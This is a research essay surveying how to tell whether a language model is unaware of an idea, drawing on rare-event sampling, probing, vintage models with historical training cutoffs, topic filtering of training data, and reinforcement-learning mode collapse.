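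Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, go further into the tail with a different technique. Their program repeatedly cuts a finished text short, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the new ending by a rule that favours unusual texts. They then correct for this bias. Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million ordinary samples, they estimated densities orders of magnitude lower than those samples revealed.

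In a search for very hard-to-read passages from a model trained on children's stories, many of the extreme examples turned out to be the same syllable repeated over and over, including a character whose name kept growing by another "ru". Text far out of reach of sampling may therefore be just a malfunction rather than a neglected idea.

These methods could in principle estimate how often the pre-1931 model would mention a hovering machine. The program would need a score that rises gradually as an answer gets closer to the idea, for instance by mentioning flight and then machines that rise vertically. Dorman and colleagues warn that events that are simply present or absent are harder to study, because there is little to guide the search. An accurate estimate of $10^{-9}$ would still not show how much of that probability came from something the model had learned and how much from the small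 probability that training leaves on nearly every token.

### How much the prompt decides

So far the prompt has stayed fixed, but changing it can change $s$ by many orders of magnitude. The pre-1931 model might never mention a hovering machine when someone asks how to get sailors off a wreck. If the question adds that boats and rocket lines have failed and help must come from above, the probability of mentioning one could be much higher.

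Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a given behaviour. The highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts rises in a regular way as the set grows, so a small test can predict the result of a much larger one. For requests about dangerous substances, 86% of their forecasts from 900 prompts were within a factor of ten of the worst case among 90,000. A model that never shows a behaviour on a few hundred prompts may therefore have a fairly high chance of showing it on one of the next hundred thousand.

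We could try to avoid this dependence by counting an idea as reachable if any prompt produces it. Control theory, the study of how inputs steer a system, suggests ways to make this precise. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text makes the model produce that sentence almost certainly within a set number of steps. A shorter time limit, such as one working day of someone writing prompts, makes the definition harder to satisfy.

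*What's the Magic Word?* (2023) shows that adding four or fewer tokens to a prompt is sometimes enough to turn one of the least likely next tokens into the most likely. A token with a low probability under one prompt may therefore be within reach under a slightly different one. The paper also proves a condition that an output of self-attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, must meet to be reachable. Meeting the condition does not guarantee that the output is reachable.

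Greedy decoding also limits how many strings a model can produce from prompts of a given length, because each prompt has only one continuation. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ prompts of ten tokens but $10^{100}$ strings of twenty tokens, so almost none of those strings can be the continuation of a ten-token prompt.

Longer prompts create the opposite problem, because they put too much within reach. A user can type a sentence and ask the model to repeat it, so a model that copies reliably can reach any sentence short enough to fit in the prompt. A trivial program that prints whatever the user types can do the same. If any prompt is allowed, reach depends on what the user supplies as much as on the model.

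### Inputs that no prompt can supply

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves a result about transformers that bears on this question but may not settle it. When the inputs and outputs are lists of vectors, the standard transformer design in GPT-style models is surjective, meaning that every possible output comes from some input.

In this design, each block adds a correction to its input:

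$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

Here LN is a normalisation step that keeps its result within a fixed size, and $f$ is any continuous function, so the correction can never exceed some limit, however large $x$ is. To see why this makes a block surjective, suppose $x$ is a single number, the correction is always between −5 and 5, and the target output is 100. At $x = 95$ the output is at most 100, and at $x = 105$ it is at least 100. Since the output changes continuously, it must equal 100 at one of these points or somewhere in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for vectors. A stack of such blocks is surjective because each block is.

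The inputs in this proof can be any vectors. An ordinary prompt can supply only the vectors of tokens in the vocabulary, and the model then has to write its answer one token at a time. Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems do not directly apply to prompts in that setting. To illustrate their result, they chose input vectors freely and got the last layer of GPT-2, a model released in 2019, to give a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article.

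Jiang and Haghtalab point out, in discussing copyright, that a model's ability to output a sentence does not prove that the sentence was in its training data. The same caution applies to awareness. GPT-2 could not have learned about events in 2025, so if it outputs a sentence about them, the information came from whoever searched for the input. They note that a function that returns its input is surjective too. Their proof for a single block requires only that $f$ be continuous, so it also covers untrained networks with random weights.

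Whether sampling from a model can reach an idea is evidence about the model's awareness only if the prompt doesn't contain the idea, since otherwise the model could just copy it. But a prompt can also hint at the idea, and it isn't obvious how strong a hint can be before it gives the idea away.

### True answers that never turn up

Even with a fair prompt, sampling can fail to produce an answer that the model contains information about. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out* on three open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with seven to nine billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions, each asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label or a book's author. Such questions usually have one clear answer, which is hard to guess.

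For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers at a temperature of one, added the model's greedy answer, and had another language model mark them as right or wrong. They then compared several ways of scoring the answers. Some used only the model's output, such as the probability of the answer or the probability that the model would call it true. Another used a probe they trained, on separate questions, to predict from the hidden activations whether an answer was correct.

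To measure knowledge of a fact, they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculate the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. With two correct wordings and 50 wrong answers, there are 100 pairs, and a method that ranks 80 of them correctly scores 0.8. The probe scored on average 40% higher than the best method based on output. The gap was 57% for the Gemma model but only 14% for the Llama model.

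For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the true answer to these samples and had the probe score them all. In 9% of all the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model had not given it once in 1,000 attempts.

Chance could explain only some of these cases if there are many wrong answers. With 100 different wrong answers, a random ranking would put the true one first about 1% of the time. Some of the true answers may also have been just rare enough to be missed, since 1,000 samples can miss an answer with a probability as high as 0.3%. But the result is still a problem for the proposal that a model is unaware of whatever it practically never produces. For these questions, the model's activations distinguished the right answer from all the wrong ones it had produced, which would be strange if the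 model contained nothing about the fact.

The probe could do this only after someone had supplied the answer. A person who cannot remember an author's name may still pick it out from a list, which shows that they had stored the name but not that it had come to mind. The study is evidence of something like this recognition. It doesn't show that the true answer played any part in the model's processing before Gekhman and colleagues added it. It also doesn't show that the model would use the information the probe found, which is a further requirement for an internal representation.

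These answers also differ from the helicopter case. A model that fails to name a book's author can still have the concept of an author, a representation of the book and perhaps plenty of information about the person. It may never produce the true sentence because it attributes the book to someone else. It would then resemble the second share buyer, who was sure that nobody would sue, more than the third. Finding unawareness by sampling would require looking for ideas that never come up even as rejected alternatives, and even then the model might have considered them without writing them down.

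The gap between recognising and producing an answer also limits accuracy in practice. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose by 12% relative to greedy decoding. They estimate that it would have risen by a further 40% if the model had also produced the true answers that the probe would have chosen.

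## Unawareness as having no internal representation

The *Inside-Out* study found that a model's activations could be used to identify true answers that never appeared in a thousand samples, so unawareness might depend on the activations rather than the text. On this proposal, a model is unaware of a possibility when it has no internal representation of it, which is roughly like a person being unable to think of it. The pre-1931 model would be unaware of helicopters if no pattern in its activations represented such a machine, even if the word sometimes appeared in its answers.

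### What counts as a representation

A pattern of activations should meet three conditions before we say that it represents helicopters. First, it has to appear when a text describes a helicopter, whether or not the text uses the word. Second, it has to separate helicopters from similar things such as aeroplanes and airships, because a pattern that appears for all of them would represent aircraft in general. Third, later computation has to use the pattern in a way that fits its content. If a researcher added it to the activations halfway through a story about a rescue, the model should become more likely to write about hovering and less likely to mention a runway.

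*Representation in large language models* proposes similar conditions. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. The paper treats these four conditions as jointly sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary. Its example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available where it was printed. Someone who navigates with the map uses only the information about the streets, so for that person the map represents the streets but not the ink.

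The behaviour has to be robust, but it doesn't have to succeed. A traveller who always holds the map upside down is still using it to navigate, even though he consistently gets lost. Likewise, a model could represent helicopters and still be wrong about nearly everything to do with them.

Carrying information is the easiest condition to meet. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a deterministic model's input constrains all its later activations, so the activations contain no information that was absent from the input. But they can easily contain information about the input's spelling. When the pre-1931 model reads "helicopter", its activations will differ from those for "aeroplane", and a probe could learn to tell the two words apart. The model might use the difference to repeat the word correctly later in the sentence. The activations would then represent the word. To show that they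 also represented the machine, a researcher would have to find the same pattern for "a craft that hangs in the air beneath a turning screw", and show that it affected what the model wrote about landing or fuel.

A model may have learned almost nothing about a word even if the word has its own token. Vocabularies often include *glitch tokens*, which make a model behave erratically when they appear in its input. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes them to training text in which the token occurred too rarely for the model to learn a stable vector for it. To find such tokens, researchers in *MUTANT* (2025) added dummy tokens, which never occurred in the training data, to the vocabulary. They then averaged the dummy tokens' vectors and looked for ordinary tokens with similar vectors. The model still gives the dummy tokens a positive probability, although it had no text from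 which to learn a meaning for them.

### Models whose reading stops at a date

It is hard to know which ideas an ordinary model's training text left out. Vintage models come closer to a controlled case because their developers tried to exclude everything written after a certain year. Examples include talkie, the pre-1931 model from Levine and colleagues, and TypewriterLM, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Language Model from 1913*. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a vintage model for Classical Chinese, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes one for Polish.

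| Model | Parameters | Training text | Intended cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | end of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Lüshi-1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters | 1840 |
| Wieszcz-XIX, largest version | 349 million | 3.1 billion words | 1918 |

All four projects measured surprise, usually in bits per byte of text. A 100-byte description with a surprise of one bit per byte has a probability of $2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. In the test of talkie on nearly 5,000 dated events, surprise rose most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off.

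Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They gave TypewriterLM a short lead-in asking for its thoughts on an event, then measured its surprise at the description and year that followed. TypewriterLM's surprise began to rise around its cutoff and settled at a higher level, while the surprise of Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, stayed flat.

They also asked the vintage models to explain 1,744 of the events and give the year. The strict rule required the right year and some correct information beyond the question, while the relaxed rule required only the correct information. The version of TypewriterLM that did best under the strict rule passed it for 6.2% of events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after. Under the relaxed rule, it passed for 20.3% and 0.6%. Talkie's conversational version passed the strict rule for 34.5% of events before its own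 cutoff and 0.0% of those after, and the relaxed rule for 53.3% and 0.9%.

We would expect the drop at the cutoff if the models had never read about the later events. But TypewriterLM also failed the strict test on almost 94% of the earlier events, many of which were presumably in its training text. A model's failure to explain an event is therefore weak evidence that the model has no representation of anything involved in the event.

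Liu's design addresses a different problem, that passages about later years may be harder to predict. The test text is imperial annals compiled between 1914 and 1927, covering the years 1645 to 1911. Liu divided Lüshi-1840's surprise on passages about each period by that of Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model. The ratio was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840, so relative surprise was 1.38 times as high after the cutoff (95% interval 1.33 to 1.44). For four modern general-purpose models, the same before-and-after comparison gave values between 0.99 and 1.01.

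Liu then trained smaller models, with 294 million parameters each, to test whether the missing text caused the rise. One used the same training text as Lüshi-1840, and another added 34.3 million characters of later material, mostly court records, a 2.7% increase. The addition lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models' surprise stayed within 2% of each other for every decade up to the 1810s and diverged in the 1820s, where the added records begin.

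### Leaks from the future

None of these models is a perfect control, because later text gets into the archives. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version also has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries date journals. The catalogue may give only the year a series began, so a volume from the 1960s can be misdated to before 1913.

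Old Chinese books often have no date. Liu initially assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of 502 to 557. A second pipeline removed most of the late material, but a search with new markers still found some, including 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in a medical classic. None of the tests on the model revealed this remaining material. A flat or rising surprise curve therefore cannot establish that an idea was absent from the training text. Anyone using a vintage model to study one idea would have to search the archive for it.

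### Surprise is not a test for a concept

When an idea is missing from the archive, finite surprise means that the model gives a positive probability to something that was not in its training text. In Kocur's tests, the largest Polish model averaged about 4.0 bits per byte on 14 later words that the project had never used to filter its text, including the Polish for "helicopter", "radar" and "penicillin". It averaged 0.9 on words from its own period. At four bits per byte, the ten letters of *helikopter* would have a probability of about one in a trillion.

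The reverse inference, from high surprise to a missing representation, also fails. In Kocur's model, NKWD, the abbreviation for the Soviet secret police, had a very high surprise of 8.17 bits per byte. The model should have had no information about the Second World War either, but "second world war" had a surprise of only 0.73, less than the average for words of the period, because each of its words was ordinary in 1900.

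The opposite error also occurs. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 318-million-parameter model on Classical Chinese and tested it on three groups of 92 historical prompts. One group described real events, another described invented ones, and the third added an invented action to a real event. In one of these mixed prompts, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination of 1057, which he did, and then presents the art of flying. Perplexity was 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixtures. The most surprising prompts were about people in the training text, apparently because a familiar name led the model to expect something else.

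Writing style also affects a model's measured surprise. A third small model in Liu's series was trained on no text from after 1644. Its measured surprise at events after 1840 was 17% higher than that of the model whose text ended at 1840, although neither had text about those years. Liu attributes the difference to the 1840 model's familiarity with the official prose of the Qing dynasty.

### Building the idea from parts

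Even if the pre-1931 model has no ready-made representation of a helicopter, it might still be able to build one. Its archive is full of propellers, engines and hovering birds, and "a machine lifted by turning blades" combines ideas of this kind. Elliott's sense of awareness covers such combinations, so the model would be unaware of helicopters in this sense only if it lacked the resources to compose the concept.

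Elliott explains why the second is more serious. In a broad sense, a person's beliefs contain all the information that follows from them. In a narrow sense, they contain only what the person has the resources to represent, and no amount of reasoning will bring out the rest. A model that could compose the idea of a helicopter might arrive at it by thinking about lift, but a model without the necessary parts could not.

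Vintage models seem to build meanings out of familiar parts, though not always the right ones. Liu prompted two models with "The fire-wheel carriage is", using a nineteenth-century Chinese term for the train. The model trained on the misdated books continued with "what is now called a train". Lüshi-1840 continued with "so named because it has the force of fire", a reasonable guess from the characters, but without any mention of rails or passengers. When Kocur asked the Polish model when the Berlin Wall fell, it answered 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669 and treated the union as a dynastic one.

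These are a few examples that the researchers selected, but they suggest that a name is a poor test of whether a model can compose ideas. The Polish model's training data surely included text about walls and about cities under foreign rule. "The Berlin Wall fell" did not indicate how to combine those ideas, whereas "a wall that divided a city between two powers" might have. If the pre-1931 model treats "helicopter" as the name of a ship, it may still be able to represent the machine once someone describes it.

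### Learning from the prompt

A prompt can also teach a model something new. Levine and colleagues gave vintage models a standard test of programming in Python, a language invented decades after 1930. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. The vintage models did far worse than modern ones of the same design, though they improved slowly with scale. Each of their correct programs was either one simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples.

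In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward in the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. Ciphers and subtraction are much older than 1930, so the model could have applied an old idea in a new notation. But it had 100 attempts and needed to change only one character, so it could also have mostly copied the function and made the right change by luck.

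Even with better results, it would be unclear what they showed about awareness. Suppose a prompt explains helicopters and the model then reasons about them correctly. The explanation has not changed the model's weights, so they could already produce whatever pattern now represents helicopters. If that capacity counted as awareness, the model would already be aware of everything that anybody could explain to it. By the same reasoning, a small child who could later learn calculus would already be aware of it.

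A narrower rule counts an idea as within a model's resources only if the model can build it from things it already represents, given at most a short description in familiar terms. This would include a machine lifted by turning blades but exclude an unfamiliar system taught through a long series of examples, because the prompt then supplies some of the resources. The boundary is vague, and the decoding function is close to it, because the notation was new to talkie but the idea of reversing a shift probably wasn't.

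### Removing a topic from the training data

Filtering allows a cleaner comparison than history does, because developers can train two models of the same design on the same text, except that one version leaves out a chosen topic. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) did this with medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In the most thorough version, a classifier marked medical tokens, and the researchers replaced each one with a special "hidden" token that the model did not have to predict.

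The largest models trained on filtered text scored about as well as guessing on two medical examinations, but did not do noticeably worse in unrelated subjects. Their loss on medical text was so high that a model trained on unfiltered text could match it with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Models trained on filtered text could still write medical words, but almost never used them correctly. One wrote that bone cysts were a type of bacteria, then repeated the word "bacteria" over and over.

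Rathi and Radford then trained a probe to separate medical from non-medical tokens. It worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered ones, and the gap narrowed as the models got larger. But a probe that had to separate text about neurology from text about infectious disease did much worse on the filtered models. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models had learned to separate tokens they had trained on from tokens they had not, so the first probe's success may not show that they represented medicine.

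On this explanation, the filtered models have a pattern that varies with medicine but does not distinguish one part of medicine from another, so it fails the second condition for representing either part. The pattern can still affect behaviour. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, those trained with hidden tokens refused about twice as often as unfiltered ones, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. Similarly, a model could treat "helicopter" as unfamiliar without representing anything about helicopters.

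O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strongest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. The filtered models did no better than chance when scoring each possible answer to a question separately. The researchers preferred this format because multiple-choice options can reveal the right answer. On the original test, always choosing the longest of four options gave the right answer 46% of the time.

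They also wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well on these when the abstract was in the prompt. Either the models had enough general biology to understand the passage, or they could match the question to the right phrase without understanding much. The result doesn't show which, because the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract.

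### How much relearning reveals

If a model had no internal representation of a topic, we might expect it to need a lot of training to learn that topic. In *DETER* (2026), the largest model trained without medical text matched its unfiltered counterpart's loss on medical papers after only about 100,000 tokens of further training on such papers. But O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models still resisted further training on the removed topic after about 300 million tokens.

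The first result measures how well a model predicts the text of papers, while the second measures how well it answers questions. Liu's results on Qing prose suggest that a model may quickly learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers, but it may need much longer to learn the facts. Quick relearning could also mean that the model had already learned most of what it needed from biology and chemistry.

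*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains why filtering cannot rule this out. Complete filtering ensures that the weights contain no information about the removed documents, but they may still contain information useful for the topic, because the remaining text can supply it. The paper also shows that filtered models' apparent advantage in resisting further training can disappear or reverse after changes to the weights that take little compute and leave the outputs the same. The speed of relearning therefore depends partly on how a model stores its numbers, so it is an unreliable guide to whether the model already had a representation.

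Filters also miss some of the text they are meant to remove. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short scraps of it in some of the English documents it was trained on. A few stray sentences about helicopters might likewise give a model a rough idea of what a helicopter is.

### Searching the activations

Researchers can look for the representation directly by training a probe on the model's activations, but the probe can seem to find a representation that isn't there or miss one that is. To guard against false successes, they train a second probe on the same activations with shuffled or arbitrary labels. If this control probe does just as well, the original may have learned something about the labels or the words instead of the property under study. *Where meaning lives* (2026) uses the difference between the two probes' scores, called *selectivity*, as its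 main measure.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) includes a task in which six models had to name the colour of an object. Probes for this task scored at least 0.82 on the activations of every model, but control probes did as well or better each time, so the scores don't show that the probes found the task. None of the decoders the researchers tried could read out the information. Yet it was present in the models, because adding a suitable vector to the activations made most of the six perform the task, with scores from 0.48 to 0.90.

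Both errors can occur in the same network. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations at the objects' positions affected the model's answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the activations at those positions, but changing them no longer affected the answer. So a successful probe for helicopters in the pre-1931 model would need support from an experiment that changed the pattern the probe found and measured the effect on the model's output.

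Researchers also have to choose the property that a probe tests for. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by learning a large dictionary of patterns and describing each set of activations as a combination of a few of them. Researchers then label each pattern by looking at the text that triggers it. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 patterns for the model Gemma 2 9B, and kept 600 that they judged to be medical. The labels on these ranged from general health information to research on a single drug.

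If such a dictionary has no entry for a helicopter, the model may still have a representation of one, because the missing entry may reflect the dictionary's design. The researcher chooses how many entries the dictionary has, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that this number is separate from the unknown number of features in the model. A larger dictionary can also split an idea into pieces. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which may turn into separate entries for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation as a whole. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating any one dictionary as the model's unique set of features.

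Some entries do concern what a model doesn't know. According to *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions in the activations that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. Changing the activations along these directions could cause a chat model to refuse a question about an entity or to make up an answer. So a model can carry and use information about a gap in its knowledge without representing the missing facts. Similarly, the doctor knows that the oncologist is aware of other treatments but can't name one.

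A model may also spread its information about one concept across several patterns. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compared two ways of testing which year a model treats as the present. One used the link between years and verb tenses, which models learn in their main training. The other asked for the year directly, and the answer came from later training. Changing the model's weights to alter the result of one test did not alter the result of the other, even though the current year seems like a single concept. Information about helicopters could be split in the same way, with one pattern for how they fly and another for the sound they make.

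The most useful comparison for the pre-1931 model would be the "modern twin" that Levine and colleagues trained, which has the same architecture but learned from web text. A researcher could train probes on both models with descriptions of helicopters, aeroplanes and airships that never name them, run the shuffled-label control, and alter any pattern the probes found. If a pattern in the twin passed all these tests and a similar search in the pre-1931 model found nothing, that would be good evidence that the pre-1931 model had no ready concept. To find out whether it could compose one, the researcher would still have to describe the machine in words from before 1931 and see whether the model could work out what such a machine could do.

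## Unawareness as failing to come up in reasoning

The idea of a hovering machine might not come up when the pre-1931 model answers the original question, even if the model could work out from a description in familiar words how such a machine might save the sailors. Under the third proposal, the model would then be unaware of that possibility, because a model is unaware of a possibility in a given run if its reasoning never reaches it, even to reject it.

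On this definition, unawareness is a property of a run, not of a model. If an idea comes up in 30% of runs, someone who samples ten answers has a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. But a user who asks once has a 70% chance of getting an answer that the model wrote without it.

### A diagnosis missing from the list

Suppose a doctor asks a model about a family of four who have had headaches, nausea and dizziness for two weeks in January. They feel worst at home in the evenings and better at work and school. The model lists a viral infection, migraine, food poisoning and stress, and recommends rest and fluids. When the doctor then asks about carbon monoxide, the model rates it the most likely cause, notes that the symptoms depend on being in the house, and recommends that the family leave at once and have a blood test.

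The doctor has added no facts about the family. The model evidently has a good deal of information about carbon monoxide, and its high rating suggests that it had not already ruled out the diagnosis. The first answer seems to have been wrong only because the diagnosis did not come up.

### First steps that training made rare

A line of reasoning can be missing because the model never starts on it, or because the model starts but cannot finish. Zhou and Li (2026) separated these two cases in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* using Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines three or four numbers, using each once, to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9, 4 × 9 − 7 − 5, or (9 − 5) × 7 − 4. A program can list every solution to a given puzzle.

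Zhou and Li sorted the solutions into families by their first number and operator. The first two above belong to the family "4 ×" and the third to "9 −". The chance of solving a puzzle through a family $b$ is then a product:

$$P(\text{solve through } b) = P(\text{start with } b) \times P(\text{finish} \mid \text{start with } b).$$

They studied two small models during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method described in the section on sampling. They trained one themselves with an algorithm called PPO. The other had been trained with an algorithm called GRPO, and they used its public checkpoints, which are copies saved at successive stages of training.

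In the PPO run, the model first wrote answers reliably in the required format at step 50. Between then and step 275, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of all valid solutions that it found in 320 attempts per puzzle fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. In the GRPO run, the success rate rose from 12.1% to 42.9%, while the share of solutions fell from 46.7% to 26.8%. Even on the 58 puzzles that the PPO model solved at both stages, its share of the solutions fell from 56.4% to 28.6%.

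To find out what had happened to the missing solutions, Zhou and Li wrote out 1,530 valid ones and compared the probabilities that the PPO model gave their tokens at training steps 25 and 275. The log-probability of tokens in a solution's first step fell by 4.50 nats on average, making them about 90 times less probable. For later tokens it fell by 0.28 nats, making them about 1.3 times less probable. The first step is only about two tokens long, but it accounts for nearly three quarters of the total drop. In the GRPO run, the drops were 8.08 and 0.71 nats per token.

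Their simplified account of the training suggests why openings disappear. Training changes the model's preference for a family by an amount proportional to

$$q_b(\mu_b - \bar\mu),$$

where $q_b$ is the chance of starting with that family, $\mu_b$ is the success rate after doing so, and $\bar\mu$ is the average success rate. If a family's success rate is 20 percentage points above average, the push is 0.02 when the model starts there 10% of the time, but only 0.0002 when it starts there 0.1% of the time. A good opening that has become rare therefore gets little help from training.

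### Supplying the first step

If the model can still finish these solutions, it should produce them when given the start. Zhou and Li restated each puzzle to the step-275 PPO model, added a first number and operator, as in "Let me try: 4 *", and let it continue. They also tested 33 puzzles that the model had solved at step 50 but failed to solve at step 275 in 2,048 attempts each. For 32 of these, they could insert a first step into one of the model's failed attempts, at the point where it was about to try again.

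| Where the model continued from | What they added | Valid solution in the chosen family | Any valid solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restated puzzle | nothing | 1.8% | 6.0% |
| Restated puzzle | first number and operator | 21.2% | 26.1% |
| Restated puzzle | completed first calculation | 27.6% | 32.9% |
| Failed attempt | first number and operator | 17.6% | 22.7% |
| Failed attempt | a first step with no solution | 0% | 6.9% |
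| Failed attempt | nothing | 0% | 11.7% |

Part of the rise from 1.8% to 21.2% is automatic, because the opening "4 ×" already supplies the start of the solution. After the first step, choosing the rest of the arithmetic at random would succeed about 7% of the time, so the model did about three times as well as chance. At training step 50, the same openings led to a solution in the family 11.3% of the time, so training had made the model better at finishing these solutions even though it had become less likely to start them.

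The grafts are harder to interpret. When the grafted first step has no solution, the success rate is zero by definition. When Zhou and Li added nothing, the model still found some valid solution 11.7% of the time, although it had found none in its ordinary attempts. None of its ordinary answers to these puzzles were in a readable format, so some of those failures may have come from formatting rather than a missing idea.

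Vaguer help had little effect. At the retry point, the model reached a solution in the chosen family 21.1% of the time when given a completed calculation, but only 1.5% when given a phrase inviting another attempt, 1.5% when given the first number alone, and 2.3% when given a general plan. In a separate test, asking for a different valid method raised that family's share of the solutions by only 1.4 percentage points. If the diagnosis example works the same way, asking "Could it be anything else?" might not bring up carbon monoxide, even though naming it would.

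The model could handle only some of the missing families once told about them. Zhou and Li found 28 families that had made up at least 5% of its starts at training step 50 but none of its 320 attempts at training step 275. When given the first step of the reasoning, the later model finished 52.9% of the time. In a broader set of 276 families that it never started, it finished only 8.7% of the time. The third proposal fits the 28 families well, but many in the broader set may have been missing because the model could do little with them.

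Larger models also stop using some methods in ordinary mathematics after reinforcement learning. In one school problem, Henry means to bake twice as many cookies as last year, bakes 15 too many, drops 5, and has 110 left. A model with 7 billion parameters worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 64 attempts. A version trained with reinforcement learning never did, and in 53 of 64 attempts it set up an equation for the number baked last year. When Zhou and Li gave trained models first calculations that only the original models had used, the trained models reached correct answers 85.0% of the time on one set of school problems and 71.3% on a harder set.

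### Fewer solutions and fewer strategies

The cookie problem has the same answer by either method, so losing one of them did no harm there. A model that repeats one good solution may simply have no reason to look for another. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, show how far such repetition can go. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of problem with many correct solutions, including graph colouring and Python programming, and a program identifies which solution each answer gives. They measure variety by the chance that two correct answers to the same problem differ,

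$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2,$$

where $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that give solution $c$. An even split between two solutions scores 0.5.

The variety in answers from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters fell after training in 14 of 15 comparisons. The strongest commercial models' answers varied little to begin with. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each, and all 1,024 answers were correct, but each set of eight contained an average of 1.16 different colourings. In Python, where a problem had several hundred possible solutions, 512 answers included between one and four of them.

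This repetition is weak evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is unaware of the other colourings. Each prompt can be answered with a single colouring, and someone asked 512 times to name a city in France might say "Paris" every time without having forgotten Lyon. Repetition is better evidence of unawareness when the usual answer is wrong or incomplete, as in the diagnosis example. d'Aliberti and colleagues also found that different models settle on different solutions, so mixing the answers of two models covers more solutions than either model alone. A second model might therefore supply possibilities that the first one overlooks.

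Training can also narrow the range of strategies. Cheng and colleagues found that the average number of strategies per question in their samples fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. For one programming problem, the original model used three strategies in 16 answers, and the trained model used one of these, binary search, in all 16. But training can make a strategy come up more often. On another problem, all 16 of the original model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search.

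### The mention test

A mention test shows whether naming a possibility changes what a model does. The researcher saves the text at some point in a run and continues it in three ways. One branch adds nothing, the second names the possibility, and the third names an irrelevant possibility of the same kind. The researcher runs each branch many times and compares the model's choices.

In the diagnosis example, the irrelevant possibility could be malaria in a family that has not travelled. The experiment should record which medical tests and actions the model recommends, rather than how likely it says each disease is, because asking about likelihood would name the disease. The numbers below are invented to illustrate a result that would favour unawareness.

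| Branch | Recommends a carbon monoxide test | Recommends a malaria test |
|---|---|---|
| Names nothing | 2% | 0% |
| Names carbon monoxide | 75% | 0% |
| Names malaria | 3% | 5% |

Naming carbon monoxide makes the model 73 percentage points more likely to give the matching recommendation, while naming malaria makes it 5 points more likely to recommend a malaria test. If malaria tests had also risen to 70%, the most likely explanation would be that the model recommends whatever the user brings up. If naming carbon monoxide had changed nothing, the model might have already considered and rejected it, or might have too little information about it to use the name. Asking the model afterwards what carbon monoxide does to people would help distinguish between these two explanations.

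Zhou and Li's grafts have nearly this form. They continued the same failed attempts with a useful first step, a useless one, or nothing.

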